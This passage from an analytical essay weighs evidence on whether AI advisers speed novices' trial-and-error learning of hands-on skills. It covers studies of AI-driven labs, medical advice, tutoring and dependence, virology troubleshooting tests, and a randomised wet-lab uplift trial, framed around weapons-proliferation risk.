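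Each try takes r + a days, so fixing a fault takes (r + a)/p days on average. We can use this to compare a quick adviser with a reliable one. If the potter works alone, spends 4 days on each analysis and is right half the time, she needs an average of 10/0.5 = 20 days to fix a fault. With an AI that cuts the analysis to one day, each try takes 7 days, so she needs the same 20 days if its advice is right 35 per cent of the time. If it is right less often, she would fix faults faster on her own.

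The break-even point depends heavily on how long each attempt takes. If a firing took half a day, the same AI would need to be right only about 17 per cent of the time, but if it took 30 days, the AI would need to be right about 46 per cent of the time, nearly as often as she is. An adviser that guesses quickly but less accurately than the learner is therefore useful mainly when attempts are fast.

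If the suggestions aren't independent, a learner may need more or fewer than 1/p tries. She will usually need fewer if she crosses off each failed suggestion and tells the adviser about it, because the list keeps shrinking. But she may need far more if all the suggestions rest on the same mistaken belief. The engineer on the telephone, for example, could have offered ten different corrections to the users' programming without fixing the problem, which was loose screws.

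Mistakes in reading the tests also add up. If the potter and her adviser read each halving test correctly 90 per cent of the time, they get all four right only about 66 per cent of the time (0.9⁴). In roughly one case in three they would settle on the wrong cause, and she would find out only when the fix failed. Repeating a doubtful test before acting on it can be worth an extra firing.

### Choosing the next variation, and repeating

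Once the potter has a likely cause, she has to decide what to change. Changing one ingredient makes the result easy to interpret, while changing several tests more possibilities at once. She may also have to choose between the fix most likely to work and the test that would teach her most. An adviser that has the results so far can make these choices as well from a distance as at the bench. It can also compare the fourteenth firing with the third, which she may have half forgotten.

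In several recent laboratory experiments, an AI performed this step. The review *Molecular LLM Agents* (2026) usefully defines an iterative closed loop as one in which a measured result determines a later physical experiment or its conditions. Replaying a fixed protocol does not qualify, even if it is fully automated.

OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) reports one such loop, which the company ran with Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology firm with a software-controlled robotic laboratory. Cell-free protein synthesis makes proteins in a prepared mixture without growing living cells. GPT-5, released in August 2025, proposed mixtures for making a harmless fluorescent protein often used as a benchmark. Robots combined and incubated the ingredients and measured the protein yield, and GPT-5 used the results to design the next batch.

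The loop ran for six rounds over six months and tested more than 36,000 mixtures. The accompanying paper by Smith, Wong and colleagues, *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, reports that the best mixture made protein at $422 a gram, 40 per cent less than the best earlier published result of $698. The yield per litre was also 27 per cent higher.

Ginkgo's staff still had to write all the instructions that the robots followed, prepare the materials, and load and unload the machines. In its notes on the first round, GPT-5 flagged that supposedly identical samples differed by more than 40 per cent in places. To fix this, staff had to adjust the stock solutions and check by hand how accurately the machines dispensed them. The typical variation on a plate (a tray of several hundred small samples) then fell to 17 per cent.

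The largest jump in performance came in the fourth round, but the experiment cannot show what caused it. Before that round, the team gave GPT-5 internet access, data analysis software, more detailed measurements and the paper describing the best earlier result. People had also improved two of the main ingredients. Some of these changes supplied know-how, some made analysis easier, and some were ordinary human laboratory work.

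For the first three rounds, the experiment also had a second language model, playing a senior scientist, grade GPT-5's designs to test whether it could pick out good ones before anyone ran them. The best mixtures came from designs with both high and low grades, so the grades were not an obvious substitute for running the experiment. An automatic check for designs the robots could not physically carry out was more clearly useful. Only two of the 480 plates that GPT-5 designed and the laboratory ran had fundamental errors.

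The six rounds took six months, an average of a month each, although the reactions usually took about 20 hours. A round could contain more than a hundred plates, and people had to prepare materials and fix problems between rounds. So even with robots, the running time r included much more than the reaction.

*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) attributes much of the autonomy of automated laboratories to calibrated instruments, scheduling software and error-handling procedures. Such laboratories existed before anyone connected a language model to them. The review also describes a 2025 study in which models that answered questions well were not reliably competent in the laboratory. A model could therefore be a good source of know-how but do little to speed up trial and error.

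The same approach has worked in materials research. MIT News reported in September 2025 on CRESt, a system that combined published literature, experimental results and human feedback to plan experiments on fuel-cell materials. Robots made and tested the samples. After exploring more than 900 chemistries and running 3,500 electrochemical tests, the researchers found a catalyst that gave record power density in one type of fuel cell.

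Cutts, Coller and colleagues (2026) show diagnosis inside a loop more clearly in *Aptamers as a sandbox for lab-in-the-loop agentic molecular discovery*. Aptamers are short strands of DNA that stick to a particular protein, and laboratories use them in sensors and diagnostic tests. AI agents (models that can use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks) designed aptamers for the proteins thrombin and myoglobin in three rounds, each with about 1,000 candidates and about ten days of laboratory work.

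| Share of new designs that bound their target | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thrombin | 0% | 26.0% | 42.1% |
| Myoglobin | 10.2% | 3.7% | 33.5% |

The setback with myoglobin in the second round is the most informative part. The agents had relied heavily on one family of folded shapes, and many of the resulting strands also stuck to other things. Among the strands that bound anything in the comparison, the share that bound only myoglobin fell from 75 to 19 per cent. Working from the raw counts and without human help, the agents found that 97 per cent of the strands that stuck to other things belonged to that one family. They moved most of the next round's myoglobin designs to other shapes. Those shapes produced 180 of the 184 successes in the third round, and the share that bound only myoglobin recovered to 72 per cent. The researchers kept the chemical conditions of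 the test constant throughout, although the agents had recommended changing them.

Computer predictions could not have replaced the laboratory rounds. Cutts and colleagues compared 12 prediction scores with the third-round results for myoglobin, and most did about as well as chance or worse. The two that did better measured only how cleanly a strand folds, regardless of the target. One widely used type of prediction would have been misleading. As a check, the agents had included 25 designs that scored highly on it, and none worked.

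Part of the success came from choosing a problem that suits trial and error. Each candidate cost about $3, and the test showed which designs failed as well as which worked. Cutts and colleagues say that similar work on proteins usually takes three to six weeks per round, so three rounds would take nine to eighteen weeks instead of about a month, however quickly the agents analysed the results.

Neither the aptamer results nor the cost reduction at Ginkgo shows how much of the improvement was due to the language model. Human specialists would also have learned from each round, and older optimisation programs already use earlier results to choose the next experiment. The aptamer work also drew on existing knowledge. When the researchers tested eight thrombin candidates individually, the four strong binders were all modified versions of published designs. Of the four entirely new designs, two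 bound weakly and two barely bound at all.

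## What the adviser must be told, and whether the learner keeps the skill

The laboratory measured every aptamer and sent the counts to the agents, so nobody had to describe the results in words. A learner at a kiln or workbench usually has to describe what happened, and if she leaves out a detail that matters, even an AI that knows the craft well may give her the wrong advice. She may also learn less from a failure the AI explains than from one she works out herself, and then struggle when she has to work without the AI.

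### From the kiln to the answer

Suppose the potter opens her kiln and finds that the glaze has pulled away from the clay in bare patches. The cause is hand cream that was on her fingers when she carried the bowls to the glaze bucket. Between that mistake and her next firing, information passes through several stages and can be lost at most of them.

| Stage | What happens | What goes missing |
|---|---|---|
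| Event | Grease from her fingers stops the glaze from sticking. | Nothing yet |
| Noticing | She sees bare patches on the fired bowls. | The hand cream, which she has never thought about |
| Description | She writes that the glaze "came off in places". | The patches are the size of a thumb, and all near the rim. |
| Question | She asks whether the glaze was too thick. | Every other possible cause |
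| Answer | The AI says that thick glaze can do this, and adds that dust or grease can too. | Which cause best fits her bowls |
| Action | She thins the glaze and fires again. | The remark about grease |

This is Collins's "mismatched saliences" in reverse, because the learner does not realise what the adviser needs to know. An experienced potter would have mentioned the size and position of the patches unprompted, because she would know they narrow down the cause.

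The AI can recover some of this by asking. If it asked how big the patches are and where they are, she would probably mention the thumb marks, since she still has the bowls and can look again. Details that left no trace are harder to recover. If the fault depended on how long she had stirred the glaze a week earlier, she might not remember.

### A trial of medical advice

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) measured how much is lost when ordinary people consult a language model. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden severe headache, and agreed on the right action for each on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could plausibly explain the symptoms.

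The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups each used a different language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge. Each person worked through up to two scenarios, chose a course of action and named the conditions they had considered, giving 600 responses per group. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

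| Share of cases with at least one relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model, at some point in its conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant's final answer | below 34.5% | below 34.5% | below 34.5% |

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of participants with a model. The models alone identified the right course of action 56.3 per cent of the time on average. Participants who used them did so less than 44.2 per cent of the time, no better than the control group.

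The middle row of the table shows roughly where information was lost. Averaged over the three models, the share of cases in which the model named a relevant condition fell from about 95 per cent to 69 per cent when a participant described the case. The share with a relevant condition then fell by about half between the conversation and the participant's final answer. Poor reporting therefore explains only part of the loss, and the larger part came after the model had named a relevant condition.

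Participants had trouble choosing among the suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0 per cent were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions, and 38.7 per cent were correct, so their choices were only slightly better than picking at random from the models' suggestions.

Bean and colleagues also read 30 conversations closely. In 16, the participant's first message left out needed information, and in seven of those the participant mentioned more symptoms later. Several people asked narrow questions, such as whether the problem could be related to stress, and so got narrow answers. The models also made mistakes. When two people sent very similar descriptions of a bleed around the brain, the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

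Tests without real people would have missed most of this. When the researchers replaced the participants with a language model playing the patient, it named a relevant condition 60.7 per cent of the time, and its scores on each scenario did not predict how real people did.

The trial is a reasonable analogy for diagnosing a failed firing at a distance. The adviser can't examine anything, and the user decides what to mention and then has to judge which of several plausible explanations fits. Bean and colleagues point out that doctors interview patients partly because patients may not know which symptoms are important.

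The analogy fails in some ways that make the potter's task harder and others that make it easier. The scenario gave participants their symptoms in writing, while a potter has to pick the thumb marks out of everything else she can see, so she could lose more at that stage than they did. But the participants were playing a part for £2.25 and had only one chance to answer. A potter who wants her glaze to work can test the AI's three suggestions on tiles and report back. If she chooses badly from the list, she wastes a firing but can try again. She is also likely to report better by her tenth firing, since each wrong diagnosis teaches her something about what she should have mentioned.

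The models in the trial date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details. Bean and colleagues say it is unclear whether higher scores on medical tests would lead to better results with real users. Their data don't settle the question, but Command R+, which scored lowest when tested without users, mentioned relevant conditions in conversation at least as often as the other models. This suggests that more medical knowledge is not enough.

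Instrument readings can replace the learner's description. *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Tutoring vs Expert Instruction*, a randomised trial with medical students, tested software that judged simulated brain operations from measurements of the student's performance. The students did not have to recognise or describe their mistakes, and they improved both in practice and in a realistic simulated tumour removal. This works where somebody has already decided what to measure and which values are good. A temperature probe in a kiln can show how fast it cooled, but no probe would have detected the hand cream.

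### Help that stops

Even if the AI always gets a good report and gives good advice, the learner may come to depend on it. Psychologists distinguish performance, which is how well someone does during practice, from learning, which is what remains later and in new conditions. Help can raise performance without producing any learning.

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, tested this with nearly a thousand pupils at a high school in Turkey. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a mathematics topic, and pupils practised problems on it and then sat an exam without books or laptops. Each exam problem closely resembled a practice problem.

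The groups differed only in how they practised. Some classes had their books and notes. Others also had GPT Base, a chat window much like ordinary ChatGPT, running on GPT-4. A third set of classes had GPT Tutor, which used the same model with different instructions. These included the correct solution to each problem, common pupil mistakes, teachers' advice on responding to those mistakes, and a direction to give hints rather than the answer.

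| Group | Practice score | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes only | 0.28 out of 1 | 0.32 out of 1 |
| GPT Base | 0.14 higher (48%) | 0.05 lower (17%) |
| GPT Tutor | 0.36 higher (127%) | No detectable difference |

The working paper *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* suggests that GPT Base more likely did harm because pupils used it as a crutch than because it taught them wrong methods. The message they sent most often was "What is the answer?" GPT Base answered the practice problems correctly only 51 per cent of the time, and its errors sharply lowered practice scores, but those errors had no statistically significant effect at the 5 per cent level on the matching exam problems.

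The pupils with GPT Base did not notice the harm to their learning or their exam results. Those with GPT Tutor thought they had done significantly better in the exam, although they had not. A learner's impression that an AI is teaching her a craft is therefore weak evidence that it is.

GPT Tutor removed the harm but did not produce any extra learning. Another AI tutor did better in a physics course at Harvard. *AI Tutoring Outperforms Active Learning* (Kestin, Miller and colleagues, 2024) compared a lesson from this tutor with a class in which students worked on the same problems together while the lecturer gave feedback. The groups swapped after a week, so each student tried both. The median test score was 4.5 after the AI lesson and 3.5 after the class. According to KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, the tutor was instructed to encourage students to try a problem before revealing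 the answer, and Kestin gave it the feedback notes he had prepared for his own class.

The two experiments compared AI with different alternatives, a good class for the Harvard students and a textbook and their notes for the Turkish pupils. The Harvard result also concerns what students learned from a single lesson, so it is weak evidence of what they would remember months later.

Even so, how each system handled requests for help probably explains much of the contrast. GPT Base would give the student a solution. The Harvard tutor and GPT Tutor both had expert material about the specific problems, and both left the first attempt to the student. Neither study varied these features separately, so the effect of withholding answers can't be separated from the effect of the teachers' notes.

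Other trials fit the same explanation. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reviews one in which 968 people practised responding with empathy while an AI evaluated and guided their attempts. They improved by 0.98 standard deviations on most measures, a large gain. In another trial, with 211 people, access to an ordinary AI assistant raised unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. The people who gained most had asked the assistant to explain concepts. Those who had it write text for them lost their gains when they no longer had access to it, though participants had chosen how to use the assistant.

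An experiment with programmers suggests that whether people learn or become dependent on AI is not determined simply by whether it acts as a source or an accelerator, even though learners make the attempts themselves in the accelerator role. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 software developers two tasks using a programming library (a collection of ready-made code) that was new to them. Half could use an AI assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The AI group did not finish the tasks significantly faster, and according to Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, they averaged 50 per cent on the quiz against 67 per cent for the others. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code.

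Shen and Tamkin attribute the control group's better scores to meeting errors and resolving them alone. They also watched recordings of every session and sorted the AI users into six patterns. Those who had the AI generate code and then made sure they understood it averaged 86 per cent on the quiz. Those who repeatedly asked the AI to find and fix their errors averaged 24 per cent, the lowest of any pattern, and were also the slowest, at 31 minutes. Each average rests on only a few developers, since the six patterns covered just 26 people, and weaker programmers may have asked for more help. But repeatedly asking an AI what went wrong is the accelerator role, and a learner who makes every attempt herself can still miss what she would have learned most from, which is working out what went wrong.

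### How lasting the loss is

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, found a similar effect after only 10 to 15 minutes with GPT-5. In the better controlled of their two experiments with fractions, 585 people remained in the analysis. They worked on 11 problems with or without AI, then three more without it. Those who had used AI solved 71 per cent of the final problems, compared with 77 per cent for the control group. The researchers had given the AI the correct solutions, so errors in its answers cannot explain the difference.

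The deficit was concentrated among people who said they had mainly asked for answers. They solved 65 per cent of the final problems, against 76 per cent for those who had asked for hints or clarifications, and they skipped more problems. All the groups had scored about the same on a short test beforehand, but participants chose how to use the AI, so asking for answers may not have caused the difference.

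*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study of logic puzzles, found a similar result. People who asked a simulated AI for help did worse after it was gone, but how much of the reasoning they had kept doing themselves predicted their later skill better than how often they had asked.

Most of these experiments were short, and doing badly on a few problems right after losing a tool is different from losing a skill. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) makes this point about several of them and cites another study in which assistance helped immediately, with no detectable loss of skill afterwards. Fan describes a longer trial of 120 people in which those who had studied with an unrestricted chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower than the others on a surprise test 45 days later. None of these studies followed people learning a manual craft over months,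 which is the case that matters most here.

### When the AI stays available

If the potter can always ask again, she may not need to remember the answer. This is clearly true of a lookup, such as converting a kiln temperature from Fahrenheit to Celsius. Asking twenty times takes her a few minutes in a project that lasts months, and nothing goes wrong if she never learns the conversion.

Diagnosis between firings can usually wait for a reply as well, because the kiln takes days to cool. Suppose that, working alone, she needs 4 days to analyse each of her first ten firings and, having learned from those, 2 days for each later one. Over 40 firings, she spends 100 days on analysis. Now suppose an AI cuts each analysis to one day but teaches her nothing, and she loses access to it after ten firings. She spends 10 days on those, 40 on the next ten while she learns to do the analysis herself, and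 40 on the last twenty. The total is 90 days, so she still saves 10 days despite learning the skill later.

The numbers are invented, and they assume that the AI's advice is as good as her own judgement and that she loses access to it at a convenient moment. If she loses access just as the firings become expensive, she has to learn on the expensive ones. A weapons programme could lose access if the company that runs the AI closed its account, or if the programme's leaders decided that questions to an outside system were a security risk. The loss would set back a team that had relied on the AI for diagnosis much more than one that had used it to learn.

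The learner needs some skill of her own even if she always has the AI. She has to notice a problem before she can ask about it, and then judge whether the explanation fits what she sees. The participants in the medical trial had an adviser throughout and still chose badly among its suggestions. If the developers' results carry over to other crafts, a learner who leaves every diagnosis to the AI may also be slow to develop the judgement she needs to catch its mistakes, and a mistake she misses can ruin an entire firing.

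Judgements made during the work can't wait for an adviser's reply. When the wall of a bowl starts to wobble on the wheel, a potter has perhaps a second or two to ease the pressure of her fingers, and the bowl would collapse before she could type a question. Bastani and colleagues' working paper cites the US Federal Aviation Administration's recommendation that pilots limit their use of autopilot so that they could still fly safely when it failed.

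The video systems that Olvera mentions could in principle give advice in time. Trials in simulated surgery offer a little evidence on whether AI coaching helps with this sort of skill. *Real-Time Intelligent Coaching Versus Human Expert Instruction in Surgical Skills Training* covers three trials with 281 medical students. In one, students scored higher with an AI tutor than with a human expert, and in another there was no significant difference. A second review, *Artificial intelligence augmented tutoring vs expert instruction*, found a small advantage for AI tutoring but rated the evidence as low-certainty. It also found that students with an AI tutor reported more extraneous mental load, which is effort caused by how the teaching is presented rather than by the task itself.

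## What tests of models and a trial with novices show

Most of the public evidence on whether AI can help people learn laboratory craft comes from biology. By the summer of 2025, the best models, tested on their own, were outscoring specialists on troubleshooting questions. That summer, a research non-profit called Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks in a laboratory and let about half of them use these models. Those novices completed the main sequence of tasks no more often than novices who had only the internet.

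### Troubleshooting on paper

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) covers practical problems in virus laboratories, mostly experiments that have gone wrong. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, released it in 2025 with the Center for AI Safety. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, 68 experts contributed more than 500 questions drawn from their own laboratory work, and 322 remained after review, editing and testing on non-experts. Of those, 221 included an image. The test leaves out openly hazardous material, and Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* notes that the questions are not supposed to be findable online.

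*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* describes a format in which each question comes with 4 to 10 statements, and the person or model must identify all the true ones. A question for potters in this format might show a photograph of a bowl with bare patches near the rim, describe the clay, glaze and firing, and list seven statements about what went wrong and what to try next.

This makes the marking severe. If a question has six statements and someone judges each one correctly 78 per cent of the time, independently of the others, they would get the whole question right only about 22 per cent of the time (0.78⁶). With 90 per cent accuracy on each statement, they would get it right about 53 per cent of the time. A fairly small improvement in judgement can therefore double the score.

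*AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1 per cent on questions in their own specialities. OpenAI's o3, the best model at the test's release, scored 43.8 per cent and beat 94 per cent of the experts, each compared only on questions in their own field. In *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, Justen (2025) tested 27 models released between November 2022 and April 2025 and found that the top score on the questions without images rose more than fourfold over that period.

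Scores have risen more slowly since. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which SecureBio tested in April 2026, scored 52.0 per cent, more than any other model SecureBio had tested and more than any of the experts. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was the only earlier model to have outscored every expert. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) also places its model among the highest scorers, but only on the 107 questions without images, out of 279 in the version of the test it describes. The omission matters because the other 172 questions, which need an image, come closest to testing whether a model can see what has gone wrong.

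The VCT tests models in the accelerator role, for a user who can already frame the problem. In each question, an expert has already noticed the fault, decided which details matter and described them in the right technical terms, none of which the potter who wrote that her glaze "came off in places" had done. The test also ends with the model's answer, so it doesn't show whether a learner could carry out the advice or whether the model's advice would improve after a failed fix. Of the six steps of trial and error, it covers diagnosis and part of choosing the next variation.

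If the answers really aren't online, a high score on the VCT is also evidence that AI can be a source of know-how, as were the results of OpenAI's test with unpublished questions. But the VCT's experts had to work alone, typically with 15 to 30 minutes for each question. In a real laboratory, a virologist with a puzzling result would probably ask a colleague.

Developers also use ProtocolQA, which tests a narrower form of troubleshooting. According to *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), its 82 questions are based on published laboratory protocols in which the test's makers have changed or removed a step. The model reads about a hypothetical bad result and chooses the correction from a list. The model in that report did no better than similarly capable open models. The fault is always in the written instructions, so the test can't cover problems that arise when someone follows correct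 instructions, such as contamination from their hands.

### Novices answering the questions

*LLM Novice Uplift* came closer to testing real use by giving biology questions to novices. The researchers used eight sets of tasks, including the VCT, and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest. Some participants had only the internet, while others could also use several leading models from the first half of 2025. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95 per cent interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with models did better than experts on three of the four sets for which the researchers had expert scores.

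However, the models often scored higher alone than the novices did when using them. Bean and colleagues found the same with medical advice.

The study also included only ten people without a scientific background, the group that matters most here. They took the written tests, including the VCT, sometimes with models and sometimes without. The other 47 participants had technical backgrounds and did the programming tasks. Participants did all the tasks on a screen, so the study didn't test hands-on skills such as keeping something alive or measuring out a liquid.

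### Eight weeks in the laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, reports Active Site's trial, the largest public test of this kind. Earlier hands-on studies were short or had ten participants or fewer. The researchers recruited people in the Boston area with no more than two weeks' hands-on experience of the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half had a background in biological subjects.

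An independent statistician randomly assigned 76 novices to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus any current model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI. The models ran without the safety classifiers that normally screen requests. All the novices had received four hours of training in using language models before they were assigned.

Participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They had a fully equipped laboratory and a goal for each task, but no instructions, and they had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could make as many attempts as they liked within the eight weeks. Neither group could ask a person for help, because the researchers blocked email and messaging and let participants read forums but not post on them. The trial therefore measures AI's uplift over using the internet without human help, whereas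 the laser builders whom Collins studied could telephone other people.

The trial had five tasks, all using low-risk materials: measuring very small volumes of liquid with a pipette, keeping human cells alive over several generations (cell culture), assembling pieces of DNA (cloning), producing a virus that cannot replicate on its own, and measuring an amount of RNA. Staff judged the samples without knowing which group they came from. The main outcome, registered in advance, was success at all three "core" tasks (cell culture, cloning and virus production).

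The success rates in the table come from the team's summary, Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, and the P values come from the paper. Here P is the probability of a result at least this favourable to the models if they made no difference.

| Task | Internet and models | Internet only | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipetting | 82% | 78% | 0.329 |
| Cell culture | 69% | 55% | 0.059 |
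| Cloning | 16% | 18% | 0.752 |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% | 0.192 |
| RNA measurement | 10% | 7% | 0.290 |
| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% | 0.759 |

Only nine people completed the core sequence. Four of them had access to AI models (5.2 per cent of that group) and five did not (6.6 per cent). One more success in the group with models would have made the counts equal.

The clearest sign of a benefit was in cell culture, where 68.8 per cent of participants with models succeeded, against 55.3 per cent of those without. Participants with models also succeeded about six days sooner on average, a statistically significant difference, and needed fewer attempts. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the gap in success rates was wider, at 79.7 against 62.5 per cent (P = 0.025). But the researchers did not adjust for having tested several tasks. With four independent tests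 at the 5 per cent level, there is about a 19 per cent chance that at least one would look significant by luck alone (1 − 0.95⁴).

Because so few people finished the harder tasks, Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks in a statistical analysis that allows for differences between tasks and between people. They estimated that AI models would raise success on a typical task of this kind 1.4-fold, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data fit anything from a drop of about a quarter to more than a doubling, with a modest gain most likely. The researchers chose this analysis after the trial, so it carries less weight than the comparison they had registered beforehand.

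More than half the novices who had only the internet, without AI, succeeded at cell culture. People traditionally learn this task from a mentor because it depends on sterile technique and on judging by eye whether cells are healthy. Hong and colleagues say the result challenges the assumption that such tacit knowledge would make the task difficult. At least for cell culture, written material, videos and repeated attempts could often replace the mentor.

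### Why experts expected more

For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the main outcome before the results came out. The 77 were 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists.

| Median prediction for the core tasks | Internet and models | Internet only |
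|---|---|---|
| All forecasters | 27% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | 16% | 8% |
| Virologists | 40% | 30% |
| Actual result | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The virologists overestimated the novices most, even the novices who worked without models. This would fit Collins's idea of mismatched saliences. But 17 people is a small group, and the differences between the virologists and the others were not statistically significant.

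The trial's designers also expected more participants to succeed. From pilot simulations, they had assumed that 18.8 per cent of the internet group and 40.4 per cent of the model group would complete the core sequence. Their assumption of 53 per cent for cell culture without models was close to the actual rate. They were furthest off on cloning, where they assumed success rates of 58.5 per cent without models and 85.5 per cent with them. The actual rates were 18 and 16 per cent respectively.

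Models can score highly on the VCT and still have only a weak effect on novices' work in the laboratory. Specialists wrote the VCT questions in technical language, while a novice may not know which question to ask or recognise a wrong answer. Hong and colleagues also suggest that participants did not use the models as well as they could have. For example, 40 per cent of those with models never uploaded a photograph, although the models could interpret images. Better training in how to use AI might therefore have produced a larger effect.

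### Signs of each role

The trial did not set out to separate the source role from the accelerator role, but some of its results bear on the distinction.

The models seem to have helped people begin. In cloning, participants with models submitted their first request for materials sooner, but the two groups requested the correct materials at similar rates. The models often produced wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, so some participants started sooner but with the wrong sequences or materials. In cell culture, by contrast, participants could get usable step-by-step instructions from the models, and this task showed the clearest improvement.

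Participants with models also got further. Hong and colleagues divided the four tasks after pipetting into smaller steps, and the group with models had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 monitored steps. Active Site counts the steps differently in its summary and reports 16 of 17. Both counts look more decisive than they are, because participants had to complete the earlier steps to reach the later ones, so an early lead carries through the rest. A separate analysis that accounts for this ordering estimates an 81 to 96 per cent probability that models helped people progress, depending on the task.

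The exception was the end of the cloning task, which required people to assemble two different pieces of DNA without errors. Of those with models, 28.6 per cent produced at least one piece that was correct or nearly so, against 23.7 per cent of those without. But fewer people with models finished with two perfect pieces. This could be chance, because the numbers are small. One would also expect it if models were better at getting people started than at helping them find the last error.

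The evidence for the accelerator role comes mainly from the number of attempts.

| Median attempts needed to succeed | Internet and models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Pipetting | 5 | 8 |
| Cell culture | 3 | 4 |
| Cloning | 2 | 2 |
| Virus production | 2 | 2 |
| RNA measurement | 2 | 2 |

In the formula for learning time, both roles lower the number of attempts, so a median cannot show whether people needed fewer attempts because the models helped them understand their failures or because the models supplied know-how. For cloning, virus production and RNA measurement, a typical successful participant in either group needed only two attempts, which left little trial and error to shorten. Most people failed these tasks, and some never made a proper attempt.

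Between the second and eighth weeks, participants who had models became less convinced that the models helped, while those without them became more convinced that models would have helped. The first group's loss of confidence may mean that the models' early instructions were more useful than their later help with failures. But the harder tasks also came later, which could have produced the same decline.

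Both groups preferred YouTube to any single model, perhaps partly because participants with models had several to choose from, which split their votes. Those participants did use models more than any single website. But a video supplies know-how before an attempt, so YouTube competes with models as a source, and both groups had free access to it.

Neither heavier use of the models nor uploading more photographs predicted success in cell culture. This is limited evidence against the models, because the estimate for heavier use ranges from a 29 per cent reduction in the odds of success to a 173 per cent increase, and people who were struggling may have asked for more help. Of the participants' traits, only a high score on a test of non-verbal reasoning clearly predicted success.

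These results give somewhat more support to AI as a source of instructions than as an aid to diagnosis, but they don't show that models are weak at diagnosis. The gains in cell culture could have come from either role, and the remaining tasks produced too few successes to tell.

### What the trial could have missed

A trial's power is the probability that it will detect an effect of a given size. The researchers planned for 90 per cent power, based on the success rates they expected. With the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core sequence, which would raise success from 6.6 to about 12 per cent. It had a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling of the odds, which would raise success to about 17 per cent.

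The trial makes a very large effect unlikely. In the pooled analysis, the upper end of the range for a typical task is 2.62-fold. If models had raised completion to the 40 per cent the designers assumed, the difference would have been obvious.

The trial's models are also out of date. Participants began with systems such as o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5, then received GPT-5 in the seventh week and Claude Opus 4.1 only in the last few days. A co-investigator writes in METR's *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026) that developers launched four new frontier models during the trial. METR, which evaluates AI models, employs one of the trial's senior authors, so the post is an insider's account. It proposes running such trials about twice a year to check what the quicker written tests seem to show.

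No one appears to have published a repeat with 2026 models. After seeing the results, the forecasters whom Parry and colleagues surveyed gave a median prediction of 7 per cent for the model group in a 2026 repeat and 11 per cent in a 2030 repeat. These forecasts are cautious, and the same people's earlier forecasts had been far too high. Parry and colleagues point out that models' benchmark scores have tended to rise faster than forecasters expect.

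Participants also did not have to set up a laboratory, obtain materials or join the tasks into one continuous process, as a real project would require. They could not study outside the sessions. They could try virus production only after succeeding at cell culture, so those who reached it were not a random sample of their group. Some of these conditions made success easier and others made it harder, and their net effect on how useful a model is remains unclear.

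Applying these results to nuclear work requires even more caution. A virologist can write a troubleshooting question from her own experience, and other virologists can check the answer, but many of the answers about nuclear weapons are secret. A developer whose staff have no access to classified information can test whether a model knows the open literature, but cannot reliably grade answers about unpublished craft. A good score on such a test would show little about whether the model has a trained weapons designer's judgement. A government laboratory could write better questions, but it would have good reason to keep the questions and scores secret. The shortage of public results is therefore not evidence that models do badly.

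A trial with novices also differs from a state programme, which can hire engineers who already know how to run equipment and record results. These engineers could describe a failure much as the VCT's questions do, so the gap between a model's test score and its usefulness in the laboratory might be smaller for them than it was for Active Site's undergraduates. In the post, the co-investigator calls for trials with teams of experts but expects them to be considerably harder, because experts are difficult to recruit and success at new research is difficult to define.

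### A trial that would separate the roles

Researchers could find out which role helps more by giving the two kinds of help to different people learning a harmless craft. For example, they could recruit people who have never glazed a pot, randomly divide them into four groups, and ask each person to produce a smooth, even glaze within twelve firings.

| Group | Before the first firing | After each failed firing |
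|---|---|---|
| No AI | Internet | Internet |
| Source only | Internet and AI | Internet |
| Accelerator only | Internet | Internet and AI |
| Both | Internet and AI | Internet and AI |

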